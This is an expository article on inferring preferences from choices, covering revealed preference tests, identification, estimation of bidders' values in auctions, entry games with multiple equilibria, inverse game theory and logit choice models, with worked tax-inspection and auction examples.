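# Inferring Agents' Preferences from Their Observed Choices: Identification Problems and Estimation Methods

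## What it means to infer preferences from choices

Inferring preferences from choices means working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent can be a shopper, a firm bidding in an auction, a taxpayer or a computer program. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1930s, first for consumers and later for people and firms whose decisions affect one another. AI researchers have their own version, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the goal that would explain an observed sequence of actions.

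The difficulty in both fields is that what people do depends on what they believe and how well they choose, as well as on what they want. To infer what they want, an observer who sees only their actions has to assume something about the other two, and researchers disagree mainly about how much to assume.

### Preferences and payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". This differs from a claim that X is objectively better, and from simply liking X. Economists usually add two requirements. The agent can rank any two options (completeness), and an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z (transitivity). Real people can violate transitivity. Given a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each one grain of sugar sweeter than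 the last, someone who cannot taste a single grain may be indifferent between neighbouring cups but still care a good deal about the difference between the first and last cups.

A payoff, or utility, is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. If the agent chooses only among outcomes that are certain, the numbers show only a ranking, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 50, 51 describe the same preferences. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used choices among gambles to define utilities whose differences can also be compared, as differences in temperature can. If someone is indifferent between tea for certain and a coin toss between coffee and water, the utility of tea is exactly halfway between those of coffee and water. Game theorists normally use payoffs of this kind. An action's expected payoff is the average payoff of its possible outcomes, weighted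 by their probabilities.

A behavioural model is the assumed rule that turns an agent's preferences and beliefs into choices. In the simplest one, the agent always takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

### What purchases reveal

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew", drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis", and define preferences by choices rather than mental states. Economists mostly kept his method without adopting his definition. Philosophers still argue about the definition, and Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls the theory behind it completely untenable. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, identifies two common objections to the view that preferences are just patterns in behaviour. The first is that choices also depend on beliefs, so a person who leaves an umbrella at home may like getting wet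 or may expect sunshine. The second is that if preferences are supposed to cause choices, they can hardly be patterns in those choices. The dispute matters here because, if a preference is just a pattern of choice, an observer has nothing to infer and an agent can never choose by mistake.

A consumer who buys one basket of goods when another cost no more has revealed a preference for the first over the second. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace how economists turned this idea into a test. Samuelson's weak axiom forbids the consumer to reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to longer cycles, in which the consumer reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Both assumed that the observer knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price. Sydney Afriat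 dropped that assumption in 1967 and worked with a finite list of purchases, which is all an observer ever has. Hal Varian later named Afriat's condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). It rules out any cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict, meaning that the basket passed over was strictly cheaper.

Two purchases can be enough to show that no single preference ranking explains a shopper's choices. Suppose that coffee costs $2 a packet and tea $1, and a shopper buys 4 packets of coffee and 2 of tea for $10. The next week the two prices swap, and the shopper buys 2 packets of coffee and 4 of tea, again for $10. At the first week's prices, the second basket would have cost only $8, leaving $2 to buy more of both goods. So if more is better, the shopper strictly prefers the first basket. But at the second week's prices, the first basket would also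 have cost $8, so by the same reasoning the shopper strictly prefers the second, and no ranking fits both choices. There would be no conflict if the shopper had bought the baskets in the opposite order. Each week's purchase would then have cost $8 and the alternative $10, and not choosing a more expensive basket doesn't show that the shopper likes it less.

Afriat's theorem turns this into arithmetic. Look for a utility number u for each basket, and a positive number m for each week (roughly, the value of an extra dollar that week), such that for every pair of purchases s and t:

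uₛ ≤ uₜ + mₜ × (cost of basket s at week t's prices − cost of basket t at week t's prices)

For the shopper this gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2m₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2m₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(m₁ + m₂), which is impossible when both m's are positive. Afriat proved that suitable numbers exist exactly when the purchases satisfy GARP. Such numbers also yield a continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function that every purchase maximises (concave means, roughly, that additional units add less and less utility). A computer can run the check quickly on real data, and researchers have since run similar tests on AI models as well as on people.

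Passing the test shows that some sensible preferences fit the purchases, but not which ones. "Sensible" here has to include preferring more to less. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains that a consumer who is indifferent between all baskets could have made any purchases, so without this assumption the theory has no testable content. Purchases at fixed prices also can't show that utility is not concave, because any list of purchases that fits some increasing utility function fits a concave one too. So even with a single shopper and perfect records, part of the answer comes from the observer's assumptions.

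### Whether unlimited data would settle it

An observer can fail to learn an agent's preferences because there are too few observations, or because no number of observations would be enough. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) distinguishes these two problems. Preferences are identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine them uniquely. Estimation is the process of learning about them from finite data. Identification comes first because no estimator can converge on a value that unlimited data would leave undetermined.

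A 1915 case shows how serious the first kind of failure can be. The economist Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve, traced out as demand shifted. More years of the same data would have made the estimate of that curve more precise, but would not have turned it into a demand curve.

Identification can be partial. If an observer knows only that the average household spends 30% of its budget on food, the share it spends on clothing must lie between 0 and 70%. This range is the identified set, which contains every value consistent with both the data and the assumptions. Lewbel considers the inequalities of Afriat and Varian an early example of combining theory and data to obtain bounds.

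Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers a subject, Bob, a series of choices between two options. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the preferences Alice infers converge on Bob's true ones as the number of pairs grows. The main condition rules out whole regions of indifference. Whenever Bob likes x at least as much as y, there must be options very close to x and y between which he has a strict preference. The result holds even if Bob sometimes makes errors, and Alice need not know how often he does. But in every pair where he has a preference, he must pick the option he prefers more than half the time. This assumption is itself a weak behavioural model, and it fails if Bob has a steady bias towards the wrong option. Alice can also choose the pairs and offer Bob the outcomes themselves, which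 observers outside the laboratory can rarely do.

### A taxpayer and an inspector

In a game, each player chooses a strategy, and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. A player may therefore have to guess what the others will do, unlike a shopper facing posted prices. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, explain that if all the players announced their equilibrium strategies at once, none would want to reconsider.

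In a simple example, a taxpayer chooses whether to evade taxes, and an inspector chooses whether to inspect. An inspection always catches an evader. Complying is worth 0 to the taxpayer, undetected evasion is worth 1, and detected evasion is worth −F, but the observer does not know F. The inspector inspects 25% of the time, and the taxpayer evades 20% of the time.

| Taxpayer's payoff | Inspector inspects (25%) | Inspector does not inspect (75%) |
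|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer evades (20%) | −F | 1 |
| Taxpayer complies (80%) | 0 | 0 |

F is a payoff, not a sum of money. It includes the fine, the embarrassment and the paperwork, all measured relative to the gain from getting away with it.

The inspector prefers to visit only taxpayers who evade. The taxpayer prefers to evade only when no visit is coming, so no pair of fixed actions is stable and in equilibrium both sides randomise. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies a game with the same incentives, which has applications from arms control to fare dodging. Economists are still developing tax variants, such as the one in *Catch Laffer If You Can* (Distefano and Reito, 2025), where the taxpayer puts effort into hiding income and the agency decides how hard to look for it.

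Treating the inspector as a player changes the advice drawn from models of tax evasion. Pruzhansky notes that the first models covered only the taxpayer's decision, and led to the advice that a government should set an infinite fine and never inspect. That advice does not describe an equilibrium, because a taxpayer who knows that nobody inspects has no reason to fear any fine.

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues that an observer cannot read F directly off the taxpayer's behaviour, because players choose strategies and not outcomes. A taxpayer can choose to evade, but the inspector's move determines whether the evasion is detected, so the taxpayer never chooses directly between "complying" and "detected evasion". To get from the 20% to F, the observer must therefore add assumptions about what the taxpayer believes about inspections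 and how the taxpayer acts on that belief. If taxpayers think the inspection rate is 5% when it is really 25%, the same behaviour implies a different F than if they knew the true rate.

The 20% is ambiguous. Holt and Roth mention that a randomised strategy can describe either one player who randomises or a population in which fixed shares do different things. Every taxpayer may evade one year in five, or a fifth of them may always evade, in which case the evaders may just have a lower F than the others.

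The observer here knows the rules of the game, which matters more than it may seem. Nishimura (2019) lists several extensions of revealed preference from shoppers to games, including tests of Nash equilibrium and a result by Walter Bossert and Yves Sprumont on what happens when the rules are unknown. They proved that if an observer sees only the final outcomes and knows neither the structure of the game nor the number of players, any pattern of outcomes fits some game in which the players reason perfectly backwards from the last move.

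### What choices can never show

Choices cannot reveal the zero or the unit of a payoff scale. In the tax example, adding 10 to all three payoffs, or multiplying them all by 7, would leave every comparison between expected payoffs the same. The observer therefore fixes the zero and the unit by convention, which economists call normalisation. Setting complying to 0 and successful evasion to 1 fixes both, but the observer still has to estimate F, the ratio of the loss from being caught to the gain from escaping.

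Normalisations are not always harmless. Lewbel calls a normalisation free only if it doesn't affect anything the observer wants to know. Suppose an agent decides every year whether to act or do nothing, and the observer sets the payoff of doing nothing to zero in each year. This implies that doing nothing is equally good every year, which is a substantive claim about the agent rather than a mere convention, and may be false.

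Still, the missing zero and unit matter little, because predictions about behaviour do not depend on them. An ambiguity matters when it changes a counterfactual, which is a prediction of what agents would do under rules that nobody has yet observed. Suppose a government plans to double the fine for tax evasion. If taxpayers weigh gain against risk at a fixed inspection rate, a heavier fine should mean less evasion. But the political scientist George Tsebelis argued in 1989 that penalties change the behaviour of law enforcers, not offenders, according to *Policy Making for a Mixed Strategy Game between Taxpayers and Tax Authorities*. In equilibrium, the rate of offending has to keep enforcers indifferent between checking and not checking, so it depends on the enforcers' payoffs. Kim and Kim modelled the game in 1997 and found that behaviour oscillates, so the equilibrium may have little bearing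 on what people do. All these accounts can be made to fit the same evasion rate and inspection rate, but they predict different effects from the new fine.

### Five positions on how much to assume

People infer payoffs because rules change. If they never did, the observer could ignore F and extrapolate the 20%. A seller who moves to a new auction format cannot reuse the old bids, since bidders will bid differently, but what the goods are worth to each bidder should carry over. The same is true for a tax authority that changes its fines. Designers of AI systems that serve people have a further reason to infer payoffs. A system that only predicts what its user will do also predicts the user's mistakes, and it needs some estimate of what the user wants before it can help avoid them.

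Researchers take five broad positions on inferring preferences from choices. Many economists assume that the agents are in Nash equilibrium and solve for the payoffs that would make the observed behaviour a best response. Others, in both economics and AI, assume that agents make mistakes in a known pattern, usually one where mistakes that lose more are rarer than smaller ones, and fit the payoffs to the observed frequencies of choices. More cautious researchers make only a weak assumption, for instance that an agent does not do much worse over time than the best fixed action would have done, and accept a range of possible preferences. A fourth group treats the pattern of mistakes as unknown and tries to estimate it together with the preferences. Sceptics argue that behaviour alone is never enough, because almost any preferences can fit any behaviour given a suitable account of the agent's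 mistakes.

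## Assuming equilibrium play and solving for the payoffs

In a Nash equilibrium, each player correctly anticipates how often the others take each action, so the observer can use the recorded frequencies as the probabilities that player acted on. Athey and Haile (2006), in *Empirical Models of Auctions*, count this among the main insights behind modern work on auctions. The observer can then take one player at a time and find the payoffs that make the chosen action best given those probabilities, without solving the game, which can be very hard.

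The assumption is most believable when the players are experienced and have a lot of money at stake. Firms that bid for oil leases, timber or road contracts bid repeatedly, can study past results, and lose money or contracts if they misjudge their rivals. There is some evidence that they avoid even subtle mistakes. When a tract of seabed is worth the same unknown amount to whoever wins it, the winner tends to be the firm that most overestimates its value, a problem known as the winner's curse. Kenneth Hendricks, Joris Pinkse and Robert Porter compared bids for US offshore leases with the value of the oil and minerals later found there, and according to Athey and Haile the results suggest that bidders allow for the curse.

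Researchers can also use this approach to estimate what would happen under rules that nobody has tried. Ali Hortaçsu estimated how much bidders were willing to pay for Turkish treasury bills in auctions where each winner paid its own bid. His preliminary results suggested that the treasury would not have raised more by charging all the winners the same price.

### What the inspection rate reveals

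The taxpayer in the earlier example sometimes evades and sometimes complies. If one action were better than the other, a taxpayer who best-responds would always take it, so the two must have the same expected payoff. With the payoffs given earlier and an inspection rate of 25%, that means

0.25 × (−F) + 0.75 × 1 = 0, which gives F = 3.

Getting caught is three times as bad as getting away with it is good.

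This calculation uses the inspection rate but not the 20% evasion rate, which is informative about the inspector's payoffs instead. Suppose a visit costs the inspector c and catching an evader is worth g. The inspector is indifferent between visiting and staying away when 0.2 × g = c, so a catch must be worth five times the cost of a visit. Each side's frequency reveals the other side's payoffs rather than its own, because that frequency is what makes the other side indifferent.

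The observer can now predict the effect of a heavier fine. If the fine raises F to 6, the taxpayer is indifferent between evading and paying when the inspection rate is 1/(1 + F), or one in seven. Inspections fall from 25% to about 14%, and evasion stays at 20% because the inspector's payoffs haven't changed. This is Tsebelis's surprising conclusion about penalties, and it depends entirely on the assumption that both sides reach the new equilibrium.

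The estimate of F depends just as much on the assumption. If taxpayers mistakenly believe the inspection rate is 5%, the same indifference condition gives F = 19. If a fixed fifth of taxpayers do all the evading, nobody has to be indifferent, and the data imply only that F is at most 3 for the evaders and at least 3 for everyone else.

### Recovering values from sealed bids

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Bidding the full value of the good leaves no profit, so bidders shade their bids below that value, and the observer has to work out by how much. The right amount of shading depends on how high rivals are likely to bid, which in turn depends on the values the observer is trying to find. Early researchers handled this problem by assuming a particular mathematical form for the distribution of values. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal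 Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions*, showed that the distribution can be estimated without that assumption.

In the simplest case there are N bidders. Each knows what the good is worth to them, v, their values are independent draws from the same distribution, and they care only about expected profit. Let G(b) be the share of all individual bids at or below b, and g(b) the density of bids at b, meaning how thickly they cluster there. Someone who bids b beats any one rival with probability G(b), and all N − 1 of them with probability G(b)ᴺ⁻¹. The expected profit is therefore

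(v − b) × G(b)ᴺ⁻¹.

Now suppose the bidder raises the bid slightly. The cost, per extra dollar, is G(b)ᴺ⁻¹, because the bidder pays that dollar whenever the bid wins. The benefit is the profit from extra wins, (v − b) × (N − 1) × G(b)ᴺ⁻² × g(b). At the best bid the two are equal, and dividing both by G(b)ᴺ⁻² leaves

G(b) = (v − b) × (N − 1) × g(b).

Rearranging gives the estimator:

v = b + G(b) / [(N − 1) g(b)].

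Everything on the right-hand side can be observed in the auction records or estimated from them. The observer pools bids from many similar auctions to estimate G and g, uses the formula to calculate the value behind each bid, and then estimates the distribution of values from the results.

Suppose that values are spread evenly between 0 and 30. With three bidders, the equilibrium is to bid two thirds of one's value, so bids are spread evenly between 0 and 20. The observer doesn't know the values but sees from the bids that G(b) = b/20 and g(b) = 1/20, so the formula becomes v = b + b/2, and a bid of 16 implies a value of 24. For someone with that value, 16 is the best bid. It wins with probability 0.64 and earns 8 if it wins, for an expected profit of 5.12, while bids of 15 and 17 both yield about 5.06. With six bidders, the equilibrium bid rises to five sixths of value, so bids are spread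 between 0 and 25 and the formula becomes v = b + b/5. A bid of 20 then implies a value of 24.

The method also works when values are correlated, provided that the observer sees every bid and estimates each bidder's odds separately for each level of that bidder's own bid. If values are independent, the winning bids alone are enough, because the probability that all N bids fall below b is G(b)ᴺ and the observer can take the Nth root to recover G(b). Athey and Haile point out that in the standard model of ascending auctions, bids alone can't identify the distribution of correlated values, even though bidders' behaviour is much simpler. Bidders stay in until the price reaches their value, but the auction stops before the winner's limit is known.

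A more worrying problem arises when bidders know something the observer doesn't. Suppose half of all timber tracts are poor, with values between 0 and 30, and half are rich, with values between 20 and 50. Three bidders compete for each tract and can see which kind it is, but the records don't show it. A bidder who values a rich tract at 35 bids 30. But bids in the pooled records are spread evenly from 0 to 40, so the formula gives a value of 45 for that bid. The observer therefore estimates the bidder's profit margin at 15 when it is really 5.

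Bids alone also can't show whether bidders know their own values or are guessing at a common one, because some set of private values would produce the same bids in either case. Additional data can help, such as the later value of the oil or changes in the number of bidders. More rivals make the winner's curse worse, so bidders who face it should bid more cautiously when they have more rivals. Philip Haile, Han Hong and Matthew Shum based a test on this and found preliminary evidence that common values may not matter much for some timber contracts.

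Profit estimates from road-building auctions can be roughly checked against outside figures. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2007), in a draft of *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, applied the method to 1,938 bids for 414 Californian paving contracts, where the lowest bid wins and the unknown is the contractor's cost. The median estimated profit margin was 2.7% of the bid, and the mean, pulled up by a few large values, was 6.4%. The biggest contractor, Granite Construction, reported a profit margin of 3.3% to its shareholders. Accounting profits differ from economic profits, but a badly wrong estimator could easily have given 30%.

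An equilibrium model can also fail a check of this kind for unclear reasons. Susan Athey, Jonathan Levin and Enrique Seira used values estimated from sealed-bid timber auctions to predict prices in ascending ones. In several national forests, bidding in the ascending auctions was less aggressive than the competitive model predicted. They suggest that the bidders may have colluded, which is plausible, but mistaken estimates of the values would also produce a gap between predicted and actual prices.

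### Why risk aversion breaks the method

A risk-averse bidder gives up some profit for a better chance of winning, and so bids closer to the good's value. An observer who sees a high bid then can't tell whether the bidder values the good highly or is risk-averse. *Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First‐Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2009) proves that observed bids do not identify the model once it allows for risk aversion, and that the model places only weak restrictions on the bids.

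The earlier numbers show how this happens. Suppose a bidder's utility from a profit is the profit raised to the power a, where a = 1 means risk neutrality and smaller numbers mean more risk aversion. Repeating the derivation gives the same formula with the shading term multiplied by a:

v = b + a × G(b) / [(N − 1) g(b)].

In the three-bidder auctions, where bids spread evenly from 0 to 20, a = 1 implies values from 0 to 30. With a = ½, the formula becomes v = b + b/4, and the values run from 0 to 25. Both explanations fit every bid, so observing more three-bidder auctions would not distinguish them.

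Auctions with six bidders would help distinguish a = 1 from a = ½. Their bids run from 0 to 25, so a = 1 again implies values from 0 to 30, but a = ½ now implies values from 0 to 27.5. The risk-averse explanation therefore works only if goods are worth more when six people bid for them than when three do. If the observer can rule that out, only a = 1 is left. Assuming that values don't depend on the number of bidders is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that something affects one part of the problem (here, the competition) but not another (the values). It is the main one Guerre and colleagues use, and it lets them identify the whole utility function without assuming its shape.

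That assumption may not hold, since valuable goods tend to attract more bidders. In *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders*, Campo, Guerre and colleagues instead give part of the model a fixed mathematical form, leave the rest free, and use the model to test whether bidders for US Forest Service timber are risk neutral. Both approaches need information or assumptions beyond the bids to separate the value of the good from bidders' attitudes to risk.

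### Firms that enter a market, and games with several equilibria

In an auction, the observer sees bids that can take any value, but in other settings the observer often sees only a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a firm opens a shop in a town. In 1990, Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss began to treat such decisions as games in which a firm's profit depends on whether its rivals also enter. Solving for the payoffs in these games raises a new problem, because the same payoffs can support several equilibria.

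Two firms, A and B, each earn 0 if they stay out of a market. A firm that enters alone earns −1, 2 or 5, with equal probability and independently of the other firm. The firms know these profits, but the observer doesn't. If both enter, each earns 3 less than it would alone. A firm that would earn −1 alone therefore never enters, one that would earn 5 always enters, and one that would earn 2 enters only if the other stays out.

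| | B earns −1 alone | B earns 2 alone | B earns 5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A earns −1 alone | Neither enters | B enters | B enters |
| A earns 2 alone | A enters | A enters or B enters | B enters |
| A earns 5 alone | A enters | A enters | Both enter |

Each of the nine cells has probability 1/9. The usual way to estimate payoffs is to choose the ones that maximize the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed data. Here the likelihood is undefined even though the payoffs are fully specified, because the model doesn't determine which equilibrium the firms play in the middle cell. A enters alone for certain in three cells and may do so in the middle cell, so the probability of that outcome could be anything from 3/9 to 4/9. The same is true for B. Counting the middle cell for both firms makes the probabilities add up to 10/9. The middle cell also has a third equilibrium,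 in which each firm enters with probability 2/3, so both enter 4/9 of the time and neither does 1/9 of the time.

This can lead an observer to think that A is the more profitable firm when the two are identical. A could be alone in 4/9 of towns and B in 3/9 only because A is always the one that enters in the middle cell.

Bresnahan and Reiss solved this problem by modelling only how many firms enter. As long as firms don't randomise, exactly one enters in seven of the nine cells, so the probability of a single entrant is 7/9 whichever equilibrium they play. This approach discards the information about which firm entered. Elie Tamer kept that information and used only the bounds, here 3/9 and 4/9. Others add a selection rule, which gives the probability of each equilibrium when there are several. Some researchers assume a particular rule, such as an equal chance for each.

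Bajari and colleagues estimate the selection rule together with the payoffs. They first show by counting that observed choices alone can't identify the payoffs, even if the observer knows the selection rule and the distribution of the random part of profits. With two firms there are four unknown payoffs, because each firm has one for entering alone and another for entering with a rival. The data supply four outcome frequencies, but these must add up to one, so only three are independent. With five firms there are 80 payoffs and 31 independent frequencies.

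Exclusion restrictions help here too. A firm's distance from a town affects its own costs but, roughly speaking, no other firm's profit. Where B is too far away ever to enter, A faces an ordinary decision rather than a game, and its choices reveal its profit as the only entrant. Where B is certain to enter, A's choices reveal its profit with a rival. Less extreme variation also works, because it adds data faster than unknowns. If each of two firms can be at any of five distances, there are 25 combinations with three independent frequencies each, or 75 in all, against 20 payoffs and the parameters of the selection rule. Bajari and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, enough variation of this kind identifies both the payoffs and the selection rule locally, meaning that no others close to the true ones fit the data.

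They applied this to the four largest contractors in the Californian data, using distance to the job and profits from bidding that they had first estimated with the auction method above. In the published version, Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010) find that firms are more likely to play an equilibrium if it maximises their joint profits, uses mixed strategies, or has a higher Nash product (a measure of how much firms lose by deviating). They are less likely to play one if another equilibrium would be better for all of them. The evidence on mixed strategies looks weaker than the rest, because its 95% interval in the draft included zero.

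The estimated costs of preparing a bid are harder to believe. In the draft they ranged from about $23,000 for Granite, which bid on 59% of the contracts, to about $235,000 for a firm that bid on 1.4%. An industry source put the usual cost at 1% of the bid, which would be some $32,000 for an average contract. In the model, only this cost can keep a firm from bidding on a job that looks profitable, so the estimate also includes the effect of any other reason for not bidding, such as a lack of interest in paving work.

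### Inverse game theory

*Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016), a computer science paper, poses the same problem for games in general. It assumes that play is in a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players choose independently. Once the observer knows how often each combination of actions occurs, the condition that a player wouldn't gain by switching from one action to another is an inequality in which known numbers multiply the unknown payoffs. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method that computers can run quickly, can then find payoffs that satisfy every inequality, much as it finds Afriat's numbers for a shopper.

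Payoffs of zero for every outcome are always a solution. A player who doesn't care what happens never has a reason to switch strategies, so any behaviour is an equilibrium. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude this solution by requiring each player's payoffs to add up to one. That isn't always enough, because payoffs that are all equal also fit any behaviour, and they can add up to one.

The tax example had a single answer only because it fixed three of the taxpayer's four payoffs in advance. It assumed, for instance, that an honest taxpayer doesn't mind an inspection. If an inspection lowers an honest taxpayer's payoff by h, through lost time and worry, the indifference condition becomes 0.75 − 0.25F = −0.25h. Then F = 3 + h, so we can infer only the difference F − h from the inspection rate.

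The number of payoffs is also an obstacle. Twenty players with two actions each can produce more than a million combinations of actions, and every player could have a separate payoff for each. In most games that people study, however, a few numbers determine the payoffs. A driver's payoff, for example, depends on how many others use the same roads, not on who they are. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that if the observer knows this structure, the time needed to find suitable payoffs grows manageably (polynomially) with the size of the game. If the observer must also work out the structure, such as who affects whom, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

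Explaining an observed equilibrium is therefore easier than computing one, since Nash equilibria can be very hard to find even in two-player games. But to predict a counterfactual, the observer still has to compute a new equilibrium from the estimated payoffs and, if there are several, choose among them.

The problem of selection also arises in estimation. In *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) fit correlated equilibria to the choices of two players with two actions each. In coordination games, they have to estimate five extra weights that specify which of the possible equilibria the players are in. When many payoffs fit, Cui, Yu, Pinson and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, choose a central point of the feasible set because they consider it the most robust.

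Real data usually don't fit any equilibrium exactly, if only because of measurement errors. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) therefore replaces the strict conditions with a score, the suboptimality loss. For any candidate payoffs, the loss is the amount each player could have gained by switching to a best response while the others kept to their observed actions, summed over the players and averaged over the observations. The estimated payoffs are those that minimize this loss. In the tax example, if F were 2, the taxpayer could gain 0.20 by always evading. If F were 4, the taxpayer could gain 0.05 by always complying. At F = 3, the taxpayer has nothing to gain by switching, so the taxpayer's part of the loss is zero.

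When payoffs are a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, the suboptimality loss is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Computing the loss requires only one best response per player, not a full equilibrium. Ideally, the observer would minimise the distance between observed play and the equilibrium that the payoffs predict, but that is usually too hard to compute. Feik and colleagues prove that in some games a small suboptimality loss guarantees a small prediction error. The guarantee requires the game to pull play towards a single equilibrium strongly enough relative to how sharply each player's own payoff curves.

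They tested the suboptimality loss on 50 randomly generated games of Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Each game had 20 firms selling in up to seven markets. They compared the loss with an older method that fits first-order conditions, meaning the slopes of the firms' profits at the observed quantities. With almost no noise in the data, both methods predicted new equilibria nearly perfectly. Once the noise passed about 5% of the size of the observed quantities, the older method's errors rose sharply, while those of the suboptimality loss grew slowly. When the data were noisy, giving the older method more observations made it worse.

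Feik and colleagues attribute this to a milder version of the all-zero problem. When noisy observations contradict one another, the older method can reduce its error by making profits almost flat, so that the firms hardly care how much they produce. The new loss measures the whole gain from a best response and is less prone to this, although the two methods are identical when each player's payoff is linear in its own action. Even without noise, good predictions do not guarantee that the estimated payoffs are the true ones. The simulated firms played their equilibrium exactly, and the noise was random error added afterwards. If real firms consistently produced too much, the same procedure would tend to estimate payoffs that made overproduction look sensible.

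## Assuming that mistakes follow a known pattern

People often choose differently when they face the same choice again. The equilibrium calculation was based on the inference that a taxpayer who sometimes evades and sometimes complies finds the two equally good. Many researchers in economics and AI instead assume that agents choose better actions more often, though not always, by a rule whose mathematical form the observer knows. They then estimate payoffs from how often agents choose each action.

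There is good evidence that mistakes are rarer when they lose people more utility. Psychologists have long known that people judge which of two lights is brighter more accurately when the difference is larger. As Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) recount in *Time Will Tell*, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee found a similar pattern with gambles in 1951. They estimated people's utilities from the bets that those people accepted about half the time, and then looked at the other bets. People did not always choose the option with the higher estimated utility, but they chose it more often when the difference in estimated utility was larger. These findings don't establish an exact formula for how the frequency of mistakes depends on that difference, and most estimates of preferences need one.

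### From random utility to logit choice

The usual formula comes from random utility models. The agent's utility from option j is uⱼ + εⱼ, where uⱼ is the payoff the observer wants to know and εⱼ is random noise, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. The noise may represent misperception, a passing mood or differences between people. In the version the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, each option's noise is an independent draw from an extreme value distribution, in which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−λx)). The higher the precision λ, the less the noise varies.

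The choice probabilities follow in a few steps. Option k's total is below t with probability exp(−exp(−λ(t − uₖ))). Because the draws are independent, we can multiply these probabilities. The density for option j having a total of t while every other option has less is

λ × exp(λuⱼ) × exp(−λt) × exp(−S × exp(−λt)),

where S is the sum of exp(λuₖ) over all the options. Adding this up over every possible t gives

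probability of choosing j = exp(λuⱼ) / S.

This is logit choice, which AI papers call Boltzmann rationality. Dividing the probabilities of two options a and b removes S, and taking the logarithm leaves

log-odds of a over b = λ × (uₐ − u_b).

So choice frequencies identify only the product of the precision λ and the payoff difference. Someone who picks a three times as often as b may care a lot about the difference and choose carelessly, or care a little and choose carefully. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs in money and can use the formula to estimate λ. Outside the laboratory, λ and the payoffs are usually both unknown.

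The formula also implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, which can be absurd. Suppose a taxpayer who hides income in a bank 20% of the time, and otherwise complies, discovers a second, identical bank. The odds of using each bank rather than complying are one to four, so logit choice predicts that total evasion will rise to a third. Economists have more complicated models that allow similar options to have similar noise, but these have more parameters to estimate.

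### What the evasion rate reveals

In the tax example, complying is worth 0 and evading is worth 0.75 − 0.25F on average. The taxpayer evades 20% of the time, so

λ × (0.75 − 0.25F) = ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39, which gives F ≈ 3 + 5.55/λ.

F is about 8.5 if λ = 1 and about 5.8 if λ = 2, and it falls to the equilibrium answer of 3 as λ grows without limit. A careless taxpayer would evade fairly often even if evading were a bad idea, so getting caught must be very unpleasant if the evasion rate is as low as 20%.

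Unlike the equilibrium estimate, this one infers the taxpayer's payoffs from their own behaviour, which is closer to what most people would expect. But it adds a second unknown, λ, which we can't remove by normalisation because setting the payoff from successful evasion to 1 has already fixed the unit.

The choice of λ also affects predictions. If the government doubles F and inspections stay at 25%, evasion falls to about 2.9% when λ = 1 and about 1.4% when λ = 2. One pair of frequencies cannot separate λ from F, but data from a second inspection rate could help.

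### Quantal response equilibrium

Inspections probably wouldn't stay at 25%, because the inspector would react to the fall in evasion. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended random utility to games with quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Every player makes random mistakes and correctly anticipates how often the others take each action, mistakes included. If e is the evasion rate and q the inspection rate, a logit QRE of the tax game is a pair that satisfies both of these equations:

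log-odds of evading = λ × (1 − q − qF)

log-odds of inspecting = λ × (ge − c),

where g is the value of a catch to the inspector and c the cost of a visit. The two players can also have different precisions. As λ grows, a logit QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium, and at λ = 0 everyone chooses at random.

A heavier fine for tax evasion reduces only inspections in the Nash equilibrium, but in the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) it reduces evasion too. The heavier fine makes evading worse for the taxpayer at any given inspection rate, so in the QRE the taxpayer evades less often, and the inspector then has less reason to inspect.

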